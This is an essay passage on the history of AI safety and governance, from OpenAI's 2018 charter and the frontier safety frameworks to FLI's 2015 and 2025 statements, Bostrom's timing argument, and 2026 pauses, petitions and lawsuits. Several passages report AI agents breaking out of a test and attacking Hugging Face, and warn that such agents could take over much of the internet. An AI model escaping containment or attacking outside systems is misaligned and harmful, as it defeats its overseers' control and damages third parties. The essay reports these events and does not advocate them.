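In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others do so. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger, OpenAI said, might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

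This was a significant concession, since few companies promise to help a competitor win. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was close enough to AGI, careful enough and committed to the right values. If it judged the rival careless or committed to the wrong values, it would have a reason to keep racing. The founders had reasoned the same way in their emails about Google, which they didn't trust. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it would be helping another project build AGI.

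From 2023 the leading companies wrote more detailed policies. Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded after leaving OpenAI, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three work in roughly the same way. The company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and tests its models as they improve. When a model crosses a threshold, the company must have matching safeguards in place before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before developing it further.

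Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use, which draw partly on the recombinant DNA rules of the 1970s. Like the biologists at the first Asilomar meeting, the companies assumed that the work would continue and matched their precautions to the estimated danger.

In principle, such a policy could stop development permanently if nobody found adequate safeguards. But each company judges its own safeguards and can loosen its policy. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, reasoning that stopping while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe. Both companies evidently thought that somebody else would build such systems anyway.

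OpenAI soon had to apply its framework. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. At that level, OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development as well as before release. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

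The pause was limited. 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and then restarted some of it, while its largest planned run stayed on hold. The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Altman still expected to release new models soon, and GPT-6 Astra was out by September 11. A second pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that training and internal use of the most advanced models had resumed.

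So a company did interrupt its most valuable work over safety, which many people in 2015 would have thought unlikely. But the interruptions lasted weeks, and OpenAI decided when to end them. As some sceptics told Yicai's readers, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company paused for safety or because a training run was going badly.

### The return of "should"

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They asked whether people should "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us," and said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. They also pointed out that society had paused other dangerous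 technologies, including human cloning and changes to inherited DNA.

More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading AI company paused. Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but did not call for a halt to AI development.

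Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't sign the March letter because he thought it asked for too little. MIRI, which had worked on the technical problem for about two decades, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments needed to suspend work on the most advanced systems. Its governance researchers later drafted the international agreement that would track chips and restrict some AI research.

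Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a 2025 MIRI text with manifestos from two opposing camps. They noted that MIRI repeatedly mentioned an "off switch," meaning a way for governments to halt AI development. They also concluded that all three camps present AI's path as predetermined, and that Bostrom and Tegmark treat AGI as "an unavoidable milestone." These conclusions seem too strong. In 2017, Tegmark criticised the attitude that AGI is unavoidable, and MIRI would be unlikely to campaign for an off switch if it believed nobody could stop AGI.

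In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can choose or check what a system ends up wanting. In their view, a superintelligence would probably want something that people wouldn't survive, and would be capable enough to get it. They also argue that people couldn't learn from a failed attempt, because the first failure would kill them. They therefore want a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

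Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disputed several steps in its argument. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that it relies on a sudden jump in ability. If systems improve gradually, developers can study weaker ones that misbehave and fix some of the problems before everything is at stake. The title shows how far Yudkowsky and Soares had moved since 2015, when "if we build it" was the start of a research programme. They now used almost the same words to argue against building it.

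### Bostrom on when to build

Bostrom replied in early 2026 in a working paper on the best time to build superintelligence. He wrote that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," since ageing will kill nearly everyone now alive. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that went well would let them live about 1,400, which is roughly how long people would last if they always had the death rate of a healthy young adult. Let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone instead. Counting only years of life, people now alive gain from building it at once if

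(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *p* is below about 97 percent. But this compares building now with never building. If safety research is reducing *p*, waiting may be better than either.

A simplified version of the trade-off shows how much better. Let *m* be the share of people who die each year of ordinary causes. Waiting another year helps those now alive only if it reduces the risk by more than

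m × (1 − p).

If 1 percent of people die each year and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a year's delay has to cut that risk by at least 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. That reduction is fairly achievable early on but becomes difficult once the easy safety work is finished. Bostrom found that, under many assumptions, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

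Bostrom deliberately left out future generations, so his argument doesn't reverse the case for delay in *Superintelligence*, which depended on counting them equally. He disagrees sharply with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether people should build superintelligence, and has said it would be tragic if they never did. But the disagreement makes sense only if people have some control over when superintelligence arrives.

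### FLI's texts of 2015 and 2025

On October 22, 2025, FLI published its shortest and most demanding statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the announcement as it now appears on FLI's site, gives the full text. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence," and they set two conditions for lifting it. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will keep the work safe and controllable, and the public must strongly support going ahead. A short paragraph of context accompanies the statement. Most of its lines have a counterpart in the 2015 letter:

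| | January 2015 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable" | AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity" |
| What is happening | AI research "is progressing steadily" | companies have "the stated goal of building superintelligence" |
| Dangers | "potential pitfalls" | from economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction" |
| Request | more research on robust and beneficial AI | a prohibition on superintelligence |
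| What experts agree on | that AI is progressing | nothing yet, and development must wait until they agree it is safe |
| The public's part | to benefit | to give or refuse consent |

Both texts start with the benefits, and in both FLI appeals to a "broad" consensus. In 2015 the signatories called for more research because experts agreed that AI was making progress. The signatories in 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence because experts did not agree on how to control it. This shifts the burden of proof, since the insurance argument of 2015 justified preparing for even a small chance of success while development went ahead, and the 2025 statement requires development to wait for the preparation.

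The 2015 signatories endorsed making AI more capable in general, but by 2025 FLI was also distinguishing controllable tools, which it wanted, from superintelligence. In the announcement, Hardin describes the signatories as calling for "secure innovation" and not for "slowing down AI development," which is nearly what Russell and Tegmark had told their critic in December 2015. FLI could honestly repeat that reassurance because it no longer covered superintelligence.

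The coalition was much broader. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, including Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute soon announced more than 15,000, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total above 50,000. But DeepMind's founders, who had signed in 2015, were missing, as were the heads of the other leading AI companies.

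As in 2015, people could sign for incompatible reasons. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how "to safely advance toward superintelligence." The actor Stephen Fry saw "no need to reach for" it. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a requirement for adequate safety measures. All three can accept the wording "not lifted before" because it suits both readers who expect the prohibition to end and readers who hope it never will. If a government ever adopted the statement, they would have to settle whether the prohibition should end, who measures consensus, and at what point an improving tool becomes a superintelligence.

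FLI published a national US poll alongside the statement. It found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. This was much better evidence than the 2017 questionnaire, whose respondents had chosen to take part. But Tegmark overstated the result when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." Some of that 95 percent may have wanted only modest rules, and others presumably had no opinion. Even the 64 percent were judging a technology that few of them had thought much about, in a poll by an organisation that wanted it prohibited.

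### Companies, governments and a court in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI*, 2026), but by September he was asking everyone to slow down.

Employees of the leading AI companies had acted first. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, 1,171 of them, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

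Like FLI's 2015 letter, this petition calls for research, but on how to slow AI. FLI's contributors had listed some of the relevant questions in 2015, and Katja Grace had complained in 2022 that hardly anyone was working on them. The signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, let alone a decision not to build. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Thinking Machines, signed because the petition "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. FLI's 2015 letter had done the same for alignment research.

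OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not. He argued the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control were more dangerous, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. The article also reports suspicions that leading companies wanted regulators to change the rules because they were falling behind.

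Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

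Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He wrote that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers. The second reason is a version of the old argument that somebody else will build it. He wrote that self-improving AI should be pursued "very carefully, if at all," but he didn't elaborate on the possibility of not pursuing it.

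He also thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a serious argument for waiting, and it doesn't rely on inevitability. But researchers could have used the time to work on ways to verify agreements and monitor chips, which are among the tools for pacing AI that he and his colleagues said were missing in July 2026. They didn't need a powerful model to start this work in 2023, or even in 2015.

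Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei's proposal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already raised a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting. Some insiders wanted the companies to go further. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry that week and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

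Governments were much less willing to slow AI development. President Trump blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things he said wouldn't happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called a slowdown an American containment strategy, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Congress was divided, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had worried that alarmed governments would regulate AI too early, but by 2026 governments were turning down requests from the heads of the leading laboratories for help slowing down.

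On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs reject the presumption of inevitability, writing that no other industry "is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, least of all products "that could kill us all."

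The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and Meta rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include developing AGI or superintelligence at all. Much of their evidence comes from warnings by AI executives, including Musk and Amodei.

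Public officials have asked for less than the nonprofits. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Both requests put conditions on building, as the companies' own frameworks do, but a court would enforce them. The nonprofits have the harder case, because they must persuade a state judge to freeze one of the country's most valuable industries. Even if they won completely, the ruling would bind only the companies they sued and leave Chinese developers free to continue, which is the outcome Amodei warns about.

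### Whether 2015 caused the later agendas

Some of the later work traces back to FLI's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. At a Carnegie Council event (2018), the ethicist Wendell Wallach said that the "genesis" of the project he was presenting was at that meeting, which all four members of his panel had attended. Wallach had little reason to invent this connection, though people at such events tend to give generous credit when describing a project's origins.

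FLI's 2023 letter quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources," and complained that nobody was doing so. FLI had written the principles with many of the people it first brought together in Puerto Rico. Without that network, the letters of 2023 and 2025 would probably have taken a different form, though by then FLI also had a cryptocurrency gift worth hundreds of millions of dollars and depended much less on the AI industry's goodwill.

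The influence of 2015 on the technical agendas is harder to trace. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems" resembles the cheating vacuum cleaner in the 2015 research priorities, but Russell had already used the vacuum cleaner in his textbook, which nearly everyone in the field had read. Amodei and his colleagues worked on deep learning, which FLI's grants had mostly missed, and they would probably have started to worry about misbehaving neural networks anyway. Russell already had a research programme and FLI's largest technical grant when he opened his centre. 2015 seems to have brought him money and respectability sooner than he would otherwise have had them.

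The events of 2015 do much less to explain why people returned to asking whether advanced AI should be built. The calls to stop came soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the companies' calls to slow down came soon after their own agents attacked a stranger's computers. Tegmark, Russell and Soares were all central to the events of 2015, yet they ended up asking for a prohibition or something close to it. This suggests that the 2015 meetings did not lock people into a narrow set of questions, since the effect should have been strongest on those most involved. Most of the people who still treated building as settled ran companies that built AI.

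The later calls to stop also have a less direct link to 2015. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI that December partly because they thought nobody could prevent AI from being developed. Seven years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which convinced many people that someone should try to prevent it. Google had similar systems and would presumably have released one eventually, but it was in less of a hurry to do so.
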